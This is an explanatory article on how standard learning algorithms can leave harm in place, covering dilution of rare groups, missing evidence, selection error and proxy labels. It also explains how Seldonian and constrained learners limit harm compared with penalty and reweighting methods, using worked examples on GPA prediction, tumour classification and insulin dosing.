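# Why standard machine learning algorithms cause harm, and how constrained learners are compared with them

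## What a learning algorithm is asked to do, and what counts as harm

Machine learning lets a computer work out a rule from examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write it by hand. Suppose a university wants to predict its applicants' grade point averages (GPAs, on a scale up to 4.0). It has the entrance exam scores of past students and the GPAs they later earned. A learning algorithm takes these records and returns a formula, called a model, that predicts a new applicant's GPA from their exam scores. Models now influence who gets a loan or a job, how long people spend in prison and which treatment a patient receives in intensive care, according to UMass Amherst's web page *AI Safety*.

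A model can predict well overall and still harm some people. The GPA formula might overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's, and a university that used it to screen applications would then reject women who would have done well there. This can happen without anyone intending it. Researchers have built learning algorithms with an explicit limit on this kind of harm and compared them with algorithms that have no such limit. The comparisons depend on a few definitions, and it is easy to misread what the limit guarantees.

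### From records to a model

Let D be the data, which here means the records of all past students. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) defines a learning algorithm as a function a that takes D and returns a model, a(D). Θ is the set of models the algorithm could return, and θ is any one of them. If the university uses a formula that multiplies each exam score by a weight and adds the results, θ is the list of weights.

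The definition treats D as random because a different intake of students would have left different records, and the algorithm would then have returned different weights. Many training procedures also use random numbers. The tutorial from UMass Amherst counts those as part of D, so D is the only source of randomness.

To choose among formulas the algorithm needs a score. A loss is a number for how wrong one prediction is. If the formula predicts 3.2 for a student who earned 3.0, the squared loss is 0.2² = 0.04. A gap of 0.4 costs 0.16, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The average of these losses is the mean squared error (MSE), and a standard algorithm looks for the θ that makes it smallest. Equivalently, it maximises the objective function

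f(θ) = −E[(θ(X) − Y)²],

where X is an applicant's exam scores, Y is the GPA that the applicant would earn, and E is the average over the whole population of applicants.

The university cannot compute that average, because it would need the grades of people who have not enrolled yet. It can only compute the mean over the m students it has on file:

f̂(θ) = −(1/m) Σ (θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the available data. Statisticians call average loss "risk". *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) calls the true average the population risk and the sample average the empirical risk. If the university had unlimited data and put no restriction on the form of the model, it would minimise squared loss by predicting, for any set of exam scores, the average GPA of the students with those scores.

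Swapping one average for the other usually relies on the assumption that the records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every record comes from the same population, which would be false if the exam changed halfway through the period. "Independent" means that one student's record carries no information about another's, which would be false if a clerk entered one student twice. Even when both conditions hold, the swap is useful only if next year's applicants also come from that population.

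Under the i.i.d. assumption and some technical conditions, statisticians can prove that, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the data, the true average loss of the returned model exceeds that of the best model in Θ by no more than a stated margin. In van der Laan's example, a linear formula in which only a few variables matter, doubling the data halves the margin. These are strong results, but they concern only average loss, so they hold equally well for a formula that always overestimates one group and underestimates another.

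Other branches of machine learning also look for the model with the best score, but they define the score differently. Classification, which sorts cases into categories, scores a model by how often it picks the right label. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a model that makes a series of decisions, and scores it by its expected reward. A *standard learner* is any algorithm that returns the model with the best estimated average score and has no separate limit on harm.

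### Giving harm a number

Limiting harm requires a separate measure of it. The harm function g assigns a number to each model θ, and by convention g(θ) > 0 means that the model behaves unacceptably.

For the GPA formula, one candidate is the discrimination statistic d(θ): the mean prediction error for women minus the mean prediction error for men, where the error is predicted GPA minus actual GPA. Suppose a formula runs 0.06 points too low for women on average and 0.04 too high for men. Then d = −0.06 − 0.04 = −0.10. The user also chooses a tolerance ε, the largest gap he or she will accept. With ε = 0.05 GPA points,

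g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε = 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05,

which is above zero, so the formula is unacceptable. Higher predictions for one group do not count against a model by themselves, since that group may in fact earn higher grades.

Thomas and colleagues offer d as one definition among many. Someone else might want the mean *predictions* for men and women to be close, whatever their actual grades. These two requirements can conflict, because the gap in mean errors equals the gap in mean predictions minus the gap in mean actual grades. The gaps in errors and predictions can both stay within ε only if the mean actual grades differ by 2ε or less. With ε = 0.05 and an actual difference of 0.3 points, no formula satisfies both requirements, however much data the university collects.

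The same convention applies to harms that have little to do with fairness. Thomas and colleagues use it for insulin dosing in type 1 diabetes, where the harm is dangerously low blood sugar and the comparison is with the patient's current treatment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, where a second trained model scores how harmful each response is.

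| Task | g(θ) | The model is unacceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a student's GPA | absolute value of d(θ), minus ε | mean errors for women and men differ by more than ε |
| Predict whether a GPA will exceed 3.0 | absolute difference between the false negative rates for men and women, minus 0.1 | the two rates differ by more than 0.1 |
| Choose insulin doses | expected harm under the new policy, minus expected harm under the present one | the new policy makes low blood sugar worse |
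| Answer users' prompts | expected harmfulness of responses, minus a tolerance | responses are too harmful on average |

In every row, the user must say how to measure the harm but does not need to know the value of g for any particular model. A doctor can recognise a dangerous low in a day's blood sugar readings without knowing which dosing rule would cause one. The true g(θ), like the true MSE, is a property of the population, and an algorithm can only estimate it.

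### The requirement on the algorithm

An estimate can mislead, so certainty is out of reach. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, accept that nobody can in general guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur. They ask for this instead:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

When the algorithm is run on a randomly drawn data set D, the model it returns, a(D), must have a true harm value of zero or below with probability at least 1 − δ. The user picks δ, the permitted failure probability, which is commonly 0.05.

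The requirement applies to the algorithm a. Asking for the probability that one finished GPA formula is acceptable makes little sense, because its mean errors for men and women in the population either differ by more than 0.05 or they do not. The randomness comes from which records the university happened to hold.

The 95% confidence requirement must apply to the model that the algorithm finally returns. Thomas and colleagues explain why it isn't enough to keep every model that appears acceptable at 95% confidence and return the most accurate of them. Each unacceptable model has a small chance of looking acceptable in a given sample, and the algorithm searches a great many models. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The probability of returning an unacceptable model can therefore be as large as δ times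 the number of candidates, up to a maximum of 1. At δ = 0.05, twenty candidates are enough to reach that maximum.

A user can impose several limits, each with its own g and δ, and the requirement applies to each separately. Two limits at δ = 0.05 may together leave a 10% chance that at least one fails. Someone who needs both to hold can combine them into a single g that equals 0 when both hold and 1 otherwise.

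Sometimes there are too few data to support any model at the chosen δ. An algorithm may then return "No Solution Found" (NSF), which the 2019 definition counts as acceptable by setting g(NSF) ≤ 0. (The 2017 preprint prints the opposite sign, evidently by mistake, since it later treats an algorithm that always returns NSF as meeting the requirement.) NSF is harmless if the university can keep using its existing admissions procedure, but much less so if someone has to decide today. An algorithm can also satisfy the requirement perfectly and be useless, so a failure rate is of little use without the solution rate, the share of training runs that return a model.

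### How often a model harms, and how often training fails

Many harms are themselves matters of probability, and at that point readers tend to merge two different numbers. Thomas and colleagues illustrate the difference with a neural network that labels tumours benign or malignant. The harm is a missed cancer. Few would expect a classifier to miss none at all, so suppose the user sets the limit at 0.1%:

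g(θ) = (share of malignant tumours that θ labels benign) − 0.001,

and sets δ = 0.05.

The 0.1% limit applies to how often one trained classifier misses malignant tumours in patients. A classifier exactly at the limit would miss about ten out of 10,000. Its miss rate stays the same as long as the population of tumours does not change.

The 5% refers to training runs. If 1,000 hospitals each collected their own data set from the same population and ran the same algorithm on it, about 50 at most should get a classifier that misses more than 0.1% of cancers. The rest should get one that stays within that limit, or NSF. The *failure rate* is the share of runs that return a model with g above zero, and δ is the upper limit on that rate.

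So δ = 0.05 does not mean that 5% of patients come to harm or that the classifier catches 95% of cancers. A patient at one of the 950 hospitals can still be among the ten in 10,000. Tightening the 0.1% limit to 0.01% requires a better classifier, whereas lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 requires stronger evidence about the classifier, which usually means more data.

The requirement puts no limit on how bad a failure is. A classifier that misses 0.11% of cancers and one that misses 30% each count as one failed run. An alternative is to bound the expected harm, averaged over draws of the data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes high-probability bounds as more conservative, and expected-value bounds as tighter on average but allowing some violations.

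Chance-constrained optimisation, an older technique, limits the first kind of probability directly by admitting only models whose chance of causing harm is low. In its usual form, it requires the user to know the distribution from which future cases will come, but neither the hospital nor the university knows it.

### The learners under comparison

Four kinds of algorithm recur in the published comparisons.

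- A standard learner returns the model with the best estimated average score.
- A penalty method subtracts λ times the measured harm from that score and then maximises as before, so a large enough gain in accuracy can still pay for some harm.
- A learner constrained on the sample returns the best-scoring model among those whose measured harm in the training data stays within ε.
- A Seldonian algorithm keeps the probability of returning a model with true g above zero at or below δ, by testing its chosen model on held-out data and returning NSF if the model does not pass.

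A quasi-Seldonian algorithm follows the Seldonian design but needs less data because it uses a statistical bound that holds only approximately, such as one based on Student's t-test.

The university can choose a sensible ε before training because ε is in GPA points, while a value such as λ = 5 has no such meaning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off between the objective and the constraint without specifying the level of harm that will result. They recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements, but acknowledge that a model can satisfy a constraint on the training data and violate it on new data. With few records, a formula can have equal mean errors for the men and women on file but very different mean errors for the men and women who apply next year. Seldonian algorithms are designed to address this difference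 between sample and population.

### Where the question comes from

The Seldonian requirement comes from the 2017 preprint and its heavily revised version, published in *Science* in November 2019. Philip Thomas of the University of Massachusetts Amherst led both, with co-authors there, at the Universidade Federal do Rio Grande do Sul and at Stanford. They took the name from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Seldon lives in a universe where absolute laws of robotics have failed to control machines, and his own methods are probabilistic.

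Thomas and colleagues argued that the burden of preventing harm should move from the user of a learning algorithm to its designer, typically a machine learning researcher. With a standard learner, a user who wants to rule out a behaviour can remove models from Θ or alter the objective f. To remove the right models, the user must know which ones are harmful, and that depends on a population nobody has observed in full. To alter the objective, the user must find a suitable λ, which takes further data analysis. Thomas and colleagues point out that this user may be a child with a LEGO robot or a businessperson fitting a line in a spreadsheet. Under their proposal, the designer searches for an algorithm that scores well while meeting the probability requirement, and provides an interface through which users can state their own g, for instance by typing an equation or labelling past outcomes as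 bad.

The algorithm's designer takes over the statistical work, but the university still has to choose g, ε and δ, and its records still have to resemble its future applicants. If the university limits only the gap between men and women, the algorithm can meet that requirement and still produce a formula that underrates students from poor schools.

Thomas and colleagues say their framework is for users who know what they want to prevent but have had no effective way to specify it. It does not address the problem of giving machines morality or human-like values, or that of avoiding behaviour "that the user never considered". They describe the framework as their main contribution and their algorithms as proofs of principle, and warn that their results do not imply that anyone should deploy the particular models they trained.

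## Theory: how a good average can leave harm in place

A harmful model can have the best estimated average for several unrelated reasons. Its harm may fall on too few people to affect the average much. The data may contain no examples of the harm. Noise may make the model's estimated average better than its true average, or the recorded label may differ from the outcome that people care about. More data fixes only some of these problems.

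### Dilution

Suppose a share p of cases is rare in some respect, such as patients with an unusual condition or speakers with a minority accent. The average loss then splits into two parts:

average loss = (1 − p) × (loss on common cases) + p × (loss on rare cases).

Let p be 1% and let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Model A errs on 2% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. Model B errs on 3% of common cases and 5% of rare ones.

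- A: 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 60% = 2.58%
- B: 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 5% = 3.02%

On average, A makes 258 errors per 10,000 cases and B makes 302, so a standard learner returns A, which fails on most rare cases. These are the true averages, so a larger data set would only make the learner more likely to return A.

If a rare error counts w times as much as a common one, B has the lower total when 2.97 + 0.05w < 1.98 + 0.60w, which means w > 1.8. B would also have the lower total without weighting if rare cases made up more than about 1.8% of all cases, because counting each rare error 1.8 times has nearly the same effect as making rare cases 1.8 times as common.

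The same weights apply during training. Most large models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes a small change to the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The gradient, which gives that direction, splits as the loss does into (1 − p) times the gradient for common cases plus p times the gradient for rare ones. Training stops where the two terms cancel. If p is 1%, the rare loss is 99 times as steep there as the common loss. A small further change could cut the rare loss 99 times as fast as it raised the common loss, but the algorithm would not make it because the average loss would not fall.

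*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-parameter example. The majority's loss is x²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the minority's is δ(x − c)²/2, which is lowest at c. (Here δ is the minority's relative weight, not the permitted failure probability.) Their sum is lowest at x = δc/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.01, this minimum is about 1% of the way from the majority's best value to the minority's, and more training does not move it.

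A network with millions of parameters may be able to serve both groups, but training can take a long time to reach parameters that do. Bachoc and colleagues prove that, when the minority's part of the loss has a small enough slope and curvature, every stationary point of training on both groups is close to a stationary point of training on the majority alone. In an image classifier with a minority of about 3%, the two sets of parameters differed by only 0.6% in relative distance, but training took an average of 469 passes through the data to get from one to the other.

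They also cut one of the ten classes in a standard image collection from 5,000 pictures to 50, then compared how long networks took to reach 90% accuracy overall and on the rare class. A mid-sized network needed 292% more training for the rare class, the smallest network in the comparison needed 450% more, and the largest needed 145% more. Anyone who stops training once overall accuracy looks good will stop too early for the rare class. These accuracies were measured on the training pictures, so high accuracy on the rare class means only that the network fits those 50 images.

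Sometimes a model never catches up on rare facts because its capacity is limited. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to someone packing a knapsack. The model reaches the lowest average loss by using each unit of capacity where it reduces that average most, and the benefit of learning a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. Below some threshold frequency, the best allocation gives rare facts no capacity.

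To test this, Gu and colleagues trained language models on a mixture of invented biographies and ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and its recall began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, recall stayed near zero even when the model trained 16 times longer and saw each biography about 3,000 times. When biographies of real people made up 10% of the text, removing a random half of them quadrupled the number of facts learned, because each remaining fact then appeared twice as often. Doubling a model's size cut the measured threshold, the share of biographies needed for learning, by a little more than half. These experiments concern facts, not harms, and Gu and colleagues expect less abrupt jumps in varied real-world data. The same arithmetic still applies to any rare pattern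 that uses up a model's capacity.

The share p can also fall over time. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) simulates a service whose users leave when it makes mistakes and whose owner retrains it on those who stay. Two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Chance left one group slightly smaller, retraining then favoured the larger one, and in most runs the smaller group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds.

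### Missing evidence

Unlike in the dilution example, rare cases may be missing from the data altogether. An event with a probability of 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of never appearing in 300 independent cases. If the event is absent from 300 cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is no higher than about 1%. In general, the upper limit after n cases without the event is roughly 3/n. A hospital that wants 95% confidence that its classifier misses no more than 0.1% of cancers therefore needs to test it on nearly 3,000 malignant tumours, and the classifier must catch every one. The evidence is weaker if the cases are not independent, as when 300 readings come from ten patients.

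In the example above, rare cases are 1% of all cases and Model A gets 60% of them wrong, so these errors occur in 0.6% of all cases. About 16% of samples of 300 cases will contain none of these errors. Weighting the errors cannot help with those samples, because zero times any weight is zero.

Even when the event occurs a few times, the estimate of its frequency is still poor. Lam and Meesena (2026) measure this in *Safe Start* by the relative error, which is the standard deviation of an estimate divided by the quantity being estimated. For an event with probability p, the relative error after n cases is √((1 − p)/(np)). Reducing it to 10% takes 100 cases when p is 50%, 9,900 when p is 1% and 99,900 when p is 0.1%. A data set large enough to measure average accuracy can therefore be far too small to measure a rare harm.

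Average harm is even harder to estimate when rare harms are severe. Suppose a dosing rule causes 1,000 units of harm with probability 0.1% and otherwise none, so its true average harm is 1. About 74% of samples of 300 cases will contain no harm and give an estimate of 0. A single occurrence gives an estimate of 3.3, and more occurrences give higher estimates, so no sample of this size can give an estimate close to the true average.

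Importance sampling uses a simulator to generate rare events more often than they would normally occur, then corrects for the difference. Lam and Meesena describe a "curse of circularity" in using it to choose a decision: a good sampling scheme depends on which decision is best, which is what the search is meant to find out. One remedy is to revise the scheme at every step as if the current decision were the best one. A university with only its past records can't generate rare events this way because it has no simulator.

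### Selection error

Searching through many candidates raises the chance of returning an unacceptable model and also makes the chosen model look better than it is. Each model's estimated score is its true score plus noise, so the model with the highest estimate is likely to have both a good true score and noise that raised its estimate.

The effect is easiest to see when all the options are equally good, because then the winner wins entirely by luck. If the noise is normal and independent from one option to the next, the best-looking of 10 options appears about 1.5 standard errors better than it is, the best-looking of 100 about 2.5, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2. This gap grows slowly with the number of options, and van der Laan finds that error bounds do too, since making a bound hold for K models at once typically adds a term in log K.

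Suppose the university compares 100 formulas, each with a true gap of 0.09 GPA points between its mean errors for men and women. If each measured gap has a standard error of 0.02, the smallest measured gap will be about 0.09 − 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.04. That is within the tolerance of 0.05, but the formula's true gap is nearly double the tolerance.

Options also differ in how noisy their estimates are, which matters a great deal in medicine because past records contain much data on dosing rules close to current practice and little on unusual ones. If 50 familiar rules have estimates with a standard error of 0.1, 50 unusual rules have estimates with a standard error of 1, and all 100 are equally good, the rule with the highest estimate will almost always be an unusual one, overestimated by about 2.2. Thomas and colleagues report that their standard learner for insulin dosing often made low blood sugar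 worse, even though the score it maximised penalised low blood sugar. They do not attribute this to selection error, but selection error is a plausible contributor.

The figure of 2.5 applies to independent noise. Two formulas with nearly the same weights make nearly the same errors on the same records, so a search through a million neighbouring formulas may behave like a search through far fewer. Selection error also shrinks with more data, since quadrupling the number of records halves every standard error. It is easy to measure, because records not used to choose the model give an unbiased estimate of its performance, provided that nobody then chooses again.

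### Wrong target

A learning algorithm needs a label for every record, but the outcome that matters often has none, so developers substitute something that was recorded. They use arrests to measure crime, clicks to measure interest, and, in one widely used American health algorithm, they used the cost of care to measure illness.

Even an ideal model under squared loss predicts only the average recorded label, so if that average is below the true outcome for some group, the prediction is too low by the same amount. Suppose that some departments mark women 0.1 points lower than men for the same work. A formula that predicts recorded grades perfectly has a discrimination statistic of zero but still underrates women's work in those departments by 0.1 points. A limit on the gap in prediction errors would not reveal this, because the university computes the errors from the same grades. The university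 would need another measure of the work, such as blind marking of a sample.

The mismatch can be milder. Hashimoto and colleagues asked crowd workers to retype tweets using word-completion systems trained to predict the next word. The workers' comments suggested that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, but the training loss gave both the same weight.

### Is the loss to blame?

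A defender of the standard approach can reply that the fault lies with whoever chose how to weight the errors, not with averaging them. If all errors are equally bad, model A is better, since it makes 44 fewer errors in 10,000 cases. If rare errors are worse, the loss should give them more weight, and the average favours model B once they count more than 1.8 times as much as other errors.

For dilution, the reply is correct when the relative harm of each kind of error is known. Suppose a hospital judges a missed cancer to be 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The rule with the lowest expected loss flags every tumour whose probability of being malignant exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If the hospital has reliable probabilities and has agreed on the 50-to-1 ratio, it doesn't need a separate limit.

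Often, though, the user knows what limit they want but not what weight would achieve it. Suppose a model may err on at most 10% of rare cases. Any w above 1.8 selects B, which meets this limit. If B erred on 4% of common cases instead of 3%, w would have to exceed 3.6 to select B, even though the user's limit had not changed. The right weight depends on which models are available, which the user does not know before training.

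Lam and Meesena make the same point about rare catastrophes. The weight that matches a limit on the catastrophe's probability is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable objective improves as the limit loosens. They calculate heuristically that it is of order 1/p*, where p* is the probability of catastrophe at the best solution. This suggests a weight of about 100,000 for a tolerance of 0.001%. Finding the exact value requires solving the constrained problem.

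Some permitted models do not minimise the weighted total at any weight, even when they have the lowest average error. Suppose a third model, C, errs on 2.5% of common cases and 34% of rare ones, and the limit on rare-case errors is 35%. B and C both satisfy the limit, and C is the better choice because its average error is lower (2.8% against 3.0%). But C's weighted total is lower than A's only if w is above 1.90, and lower than B's only if w is below 1.71, so no weight selects C. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B for each case would do slightly better than C, with errors of 2.5% on common cases and 32.5% on rare ones. Randomising therefore solves the problem, but a hospital may be unwilling to do it.

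The reply is less useful for the other mechanisms. When missing evidence or selection makes the estimate of harm wrong, even the correct weight is applied to a wrong estimate. A very large weight also adds noise, because the total then depends on a few cases. When the label is wrong, it is fair to call the loss mistaken, but fixing it requires new measurements.

### Reweighting, minimax training and conditional value at risk

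Several methods keep a single objective and change how it adds up the losses. They suffice in different circumstances because they require different knowledge.

Reweighting multiplies each group's losses by a fixed number. If rare cases make up 1% of the data, giving them a weight of 99 makes both groups count equally. The averages become 31.0% for A and 4.0% for B, so B is clearly better. The user has to know which training cases are rare and how much they should count. Sometimes the weights have to be estimated, for instance because next year's applicants will differ from past students. Van der Laan shows that errors in the weights then add to the ordinary error from limited data. Weights also lose their influence on a model flexible enough to fit every training case exactly, because its training loss is zero under any weighting.

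Minimax training minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. A's highest group error rate is 60% and B's is 5%, so it returns B. *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between giving more weight to groups with high losses and retraining the model on the weighted average. The user no longer has to choose the weights, but still has to define the groups. Minimax training can greatly increase errors in common cases. A model that errs on 4.9% of both groups beats B on this criterion, yet over 10,000 cases it makes 188 more errors on common cases and only 0.1 fewer on rare ones. Minimax training also sets no limit on acceptable error. If the lowest achievable error rate for the worst-off group is 30%, it returns a model with that rate.

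Distributionally robust optimisation, a related approach, doesn't need group labels. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) defines it as minimising the expected loss on the worst population in a set around the observed one. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss of any group in the data, provided that the set is wide enough. The required width is (1/α − 1)², where α is the smallest group's share, so the user needs a lower bound on α. The width is 16 for a group of 20% and 9,801 for a group of 1%. The method ignores every case whose loss is below a threshold and squares the amount by which each other case exceeds it. A mislabelled record also has a high loss, and the method cannot distinguish it from a neglected person. In the simulated service, the approach held the smaller group's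 accuracy at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues nevertheless call it unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the groups it implicitly protects may not be those that have suffered discrimination.

Conditional value at risk is the mean loss over the worst cases, say the worst 1%. One can compute it without sorting the cases, as the smallest value over x of

x + E[max(L − x, 0)] / (1 − q),

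where L is the loss on a case and q is 0.99 for the worst 1%. The best x turns out to be the loss that 99% of cases do not exceed.

Conditional value at risk, the mean loss over the worst cases, needs no groups, but it needs a loss that distinguishes serious errors from minor ones. If every error has a loss of 1, the worst 1% of cases are all errors under both A and B, so both score exactly 1. Over the worst 10%, A scores 0.258 and B 0.302, the same ranking as the ordinary average gives. If a rare error instead has a loss of 1.5 and other errors stay at 1, the ordinary average still favours A, because 1.5 is below 1.8, the loss at which the two averages are equal. But the mean over the worst 1% is 1.30 for A and about 1.03 for B, so conditional value at risk favours B. The measure suits a user who can grade severity and cares most about the worst outcomes.

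The method also has little data to learn from, since the worst 1% of 300 cases is only three cases. Training can be difficult even with a simulator. Lam and Meesena used gradient descent on this objective to find an extreme value of a normal distribution, starting from its centre. Very small steps made little progress. Steps ten times as large overshot to about 5.4 and then returned slowly, and larger steps diverged. Descent worked when it began from a "safe start", a point where the tail risk was already low, and when the sampling concentrated on rare events.

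### What unconstrained learning does secure

*The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) shows that in many settings a standard learner, which minimizes only average loss, achieves approximate calibration by group without a constraint requiring it. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 predicts whether a student's GPA will exceed 3.0. The score is calibrated by group if 70% of women with a score of 0.7 go on to exceed 3.0, and the rate matches the score in the same way for men and at every other score. The calibration gap is the average distance between the score and the true rate for people in the same group with the same score.

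The reason is simple for squared loss. Suppose that the scores for a group with share p all run too high by b. Lowering them by b would reduce the average loss by pb². A learner whose average loss is already near the minimum cannot have left much of this gain untaken, so b cannot be large. The theorem makes this precise:

calibration gap ≤ 4√(excess risk / κ).

Excess risk is the score's average loss minus that of the ideal score, which gives the true rate for every combination of features and group. The constant κ depends on the loss and equals 1 for squared loss. The result also covers logistic loss, the usual choice for predicting probabilities. For a particular group with share p, the bound is 2√(excess risk / (pκ)).

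Dilution also weakens this bound, because the group's share of the population, p, is in the denominator. With squared loss and an excess risk of 0.0001, the overall gap is at most 0.04. The bound is 0.03 for a group that makes up half the population, but 0.20 for a group of 1%, which is a weak guarantee because it allows scores to be wrong by 20 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also construct cases in which no learning algorithm can make the gap shrink faster than 1/√(pn), where pn is the expected number of records from the rare group.

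The guarantee depends on having a sufficiently rich set of models, enough training data, and features that can approximately predict group membership. The last condition may fail for a GPA formula that uses only exam scores. If women earn higher grades than men with the same scores, the best single prediction for each score is too low for the women and too high for the men, however much training data there is. In practice, the features do not always need to predict group membership well. Liu and colleagues used census data on 48,842 people to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. Scores from an ordinary logistic regression were close to calibrated by gender and by race, and only slightly less so when the model could not use the group variable.

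Calibration is also a weak guarantee. It is measured against the recorded label, so a score can be perfectly calibrated to biased grades. A score that gives every woman the average rate for women and every man the average rate for men is calibrated too, but it doesn't help in choosing among applicants. Nor does calibration ensure equal treatment of people with the same outcome. Liu and colleagues prove that when groups differ in their underlying rates and prediction is imperfect, a score close enough to the ideal must give different average scores to people from different groups who had the same outcome.

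## How a constrained learner works, step by step

The university could try to keep the gap between women's and men's mean prediction errors within 0.05 GPA points by removing the formulas that break this limit before training, subtracting a penalty for the gap from the objective, or requiring the gap to be small in its own records. These designs are simpler than a Seldonian algorithm, and their weaknesses explain why a Seldonian algorithm is designed the way it is.

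### Hard limits

A hard limit shrinks Θ, the set of models the algorithm may return. The university would keep only the formulas in S = {θ : |d(θ)| ≤ 0.05}. The university cannot tell which formulas those are, because d(θ) depends on the whole population of applicants. Thomas and colleagues cite reinforcement learning algorithms that always end up with a policy from a "safe" set, but someone must supply that set.

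Hard limits work well when engineering knowledge is enough to define the set. Control engineers can prove that some systems will never enter a state listed as unsafe, and the maker of an insulin pump can cap a single dose without any data. But the cap doesn't show which of the remaining dosing rules cause low blood sugar. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) add in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* that modern models are too large and opaque for designers to build such requirements into their structure.

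### Penalties

A penalty method keeps every formula and maximises

−MSE(θ) − λ|d(θ)|.

The coefficient λ sets how much the mean squared error can increase for each point the gap shrinks. With λ = 5, the error can increase by up to 0.05 to make the gap 0.01 points smaller.

Thomas and colleagues use a synthetic hiring problem, for which they could generate as many data sets as they liked, to show how hard it is to choose λ. They needed a λ of about 4.9 to reduce the average gap to 0.1. Half that value left the gap well above 0.1, and double that value made the predictions less accurate than they needed to be. An ordinary user could not have guessed the right λ, which also depends on how the penalty is written. For the distribution they used, a penalty on the gap itself, as in their printed formula, should need a λ of only about 0.85, while a penalty on the squared gap should need about 4.25,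 so they probably used a squared penalty to compute their results.

Even a well-chosen λ does not guarantee that the gap stays within the limit. With λ = 1, a formula with a mean squared error of 0.50 and a gap of 0.02 has the same total, 0.52, as one with an error of 0.42 and a gap of 0.10. Standard theory can show that a learner's total will be close to the best possible total on new data, but, as Chamon and Ribeiro point out, this does not show whether the model meets the requirement behind the penalty. A very large λ does not help when data are scarce either, because the penalty applies only to the measured gap.

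### Limits on the measured harm

The third design lets the user state the limit directly. The algorithm minimises the average loss on the records, subject to the measured harm being no more than c. The usual technique gives the limit a Lagrange multiplier, μ, and works with the combined score

average loss + μ × (measured harm − c).

The algorithm starts with μ = 0 and finds the formula with the lowest score. If that formula has a measured gap of 0.10 and the limit c is 0.05, the algorithm raises μ in proportion to the excess and trains again. When the measured gap is below the limit, it lowers μ, though never below zero. The multiplier μ serves the same purpose as λ, but the algorithm finds its value from the data, so the user only has to choose c.

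The limit still applies to the gap measured in the sample, not to the true gap. Formulas slightly over the limit are often more accurate, so the search tends to stop at a measured gap of almost exactly 0.05. A formula whose true gap is slightly above 0.05 has nearly an even chance of having a measured gap below 0.05, and selection error further raises the risk that the chosen formula's true gap exceeds the limit.

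*Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a question-answering system for telecommunications. A small language model answers the easy questions, a larger one takes some of the harder ones, and a human expert handles the rest. Two thresholds determine which of them answers. A conventional search would choose the cheapest pair of thresholds whose measured rate of disagreement with experts is within a set limit. Hou and colleagues note that such methods cannot guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that the true rate is also within the limit.

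### What constrained learning theory proves

Measured harm approaches true harm with enough data, and Chamon and Ribeiro worked out how much data that takes. They start from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the usual guarantee on average loss. Under this guarantee, given enough records, the returned model's true loss is within a small slack s of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. Their constrained version, PACC, also requires the true harm to be at most c + s.

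They prove that every PAC learnable class is also PACC learnable, and that minimising the average loss subject to limits on the sample achieves it. With bounded losses, the number of records needed is at most

C × (v + log(1/δ)) / s²,

where C is a fixed constant and v is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. The unconstrained problem has a bound of the same form. Halving the slack quadruples the data needed. Higher confidence costs far less: for a linear classifier that uses nine exam scores, v is 10, and lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 requires only about 12% more records.

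A university with c = 0.05 and slack s = 0.02 is assured only that the gap is at most 0.07. It could set c at 0.03 to bring that bound down to 0.05, but it would need to know whether it has enough records for s = 0.02, and it can't calculate that because the theorem doesn't give a value for C.

For a neural network, even finding a model that satisfies the limit on the sample can be computationally hard. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore analyse the multiplier method, which only requires ordinary training runs. They prove that under mild conditions it comes close to the lowest loss the limit allows, apart from a fixed error that more data cannot remove. In their analysis, this error reduces accuracy but not compliance with the limit. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) extends the approach to a wider class of losses and describes a three-way trade-off. Richer models can come closer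 to the ideal solution but need more data, and stricter limits reduce accuracy more.

Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) argue in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* that the earlier guarantees also leave an error in meeting the limit that no amount of data can remove. This is because the multiplier may control only the average harm of several models, while the user needs one model.

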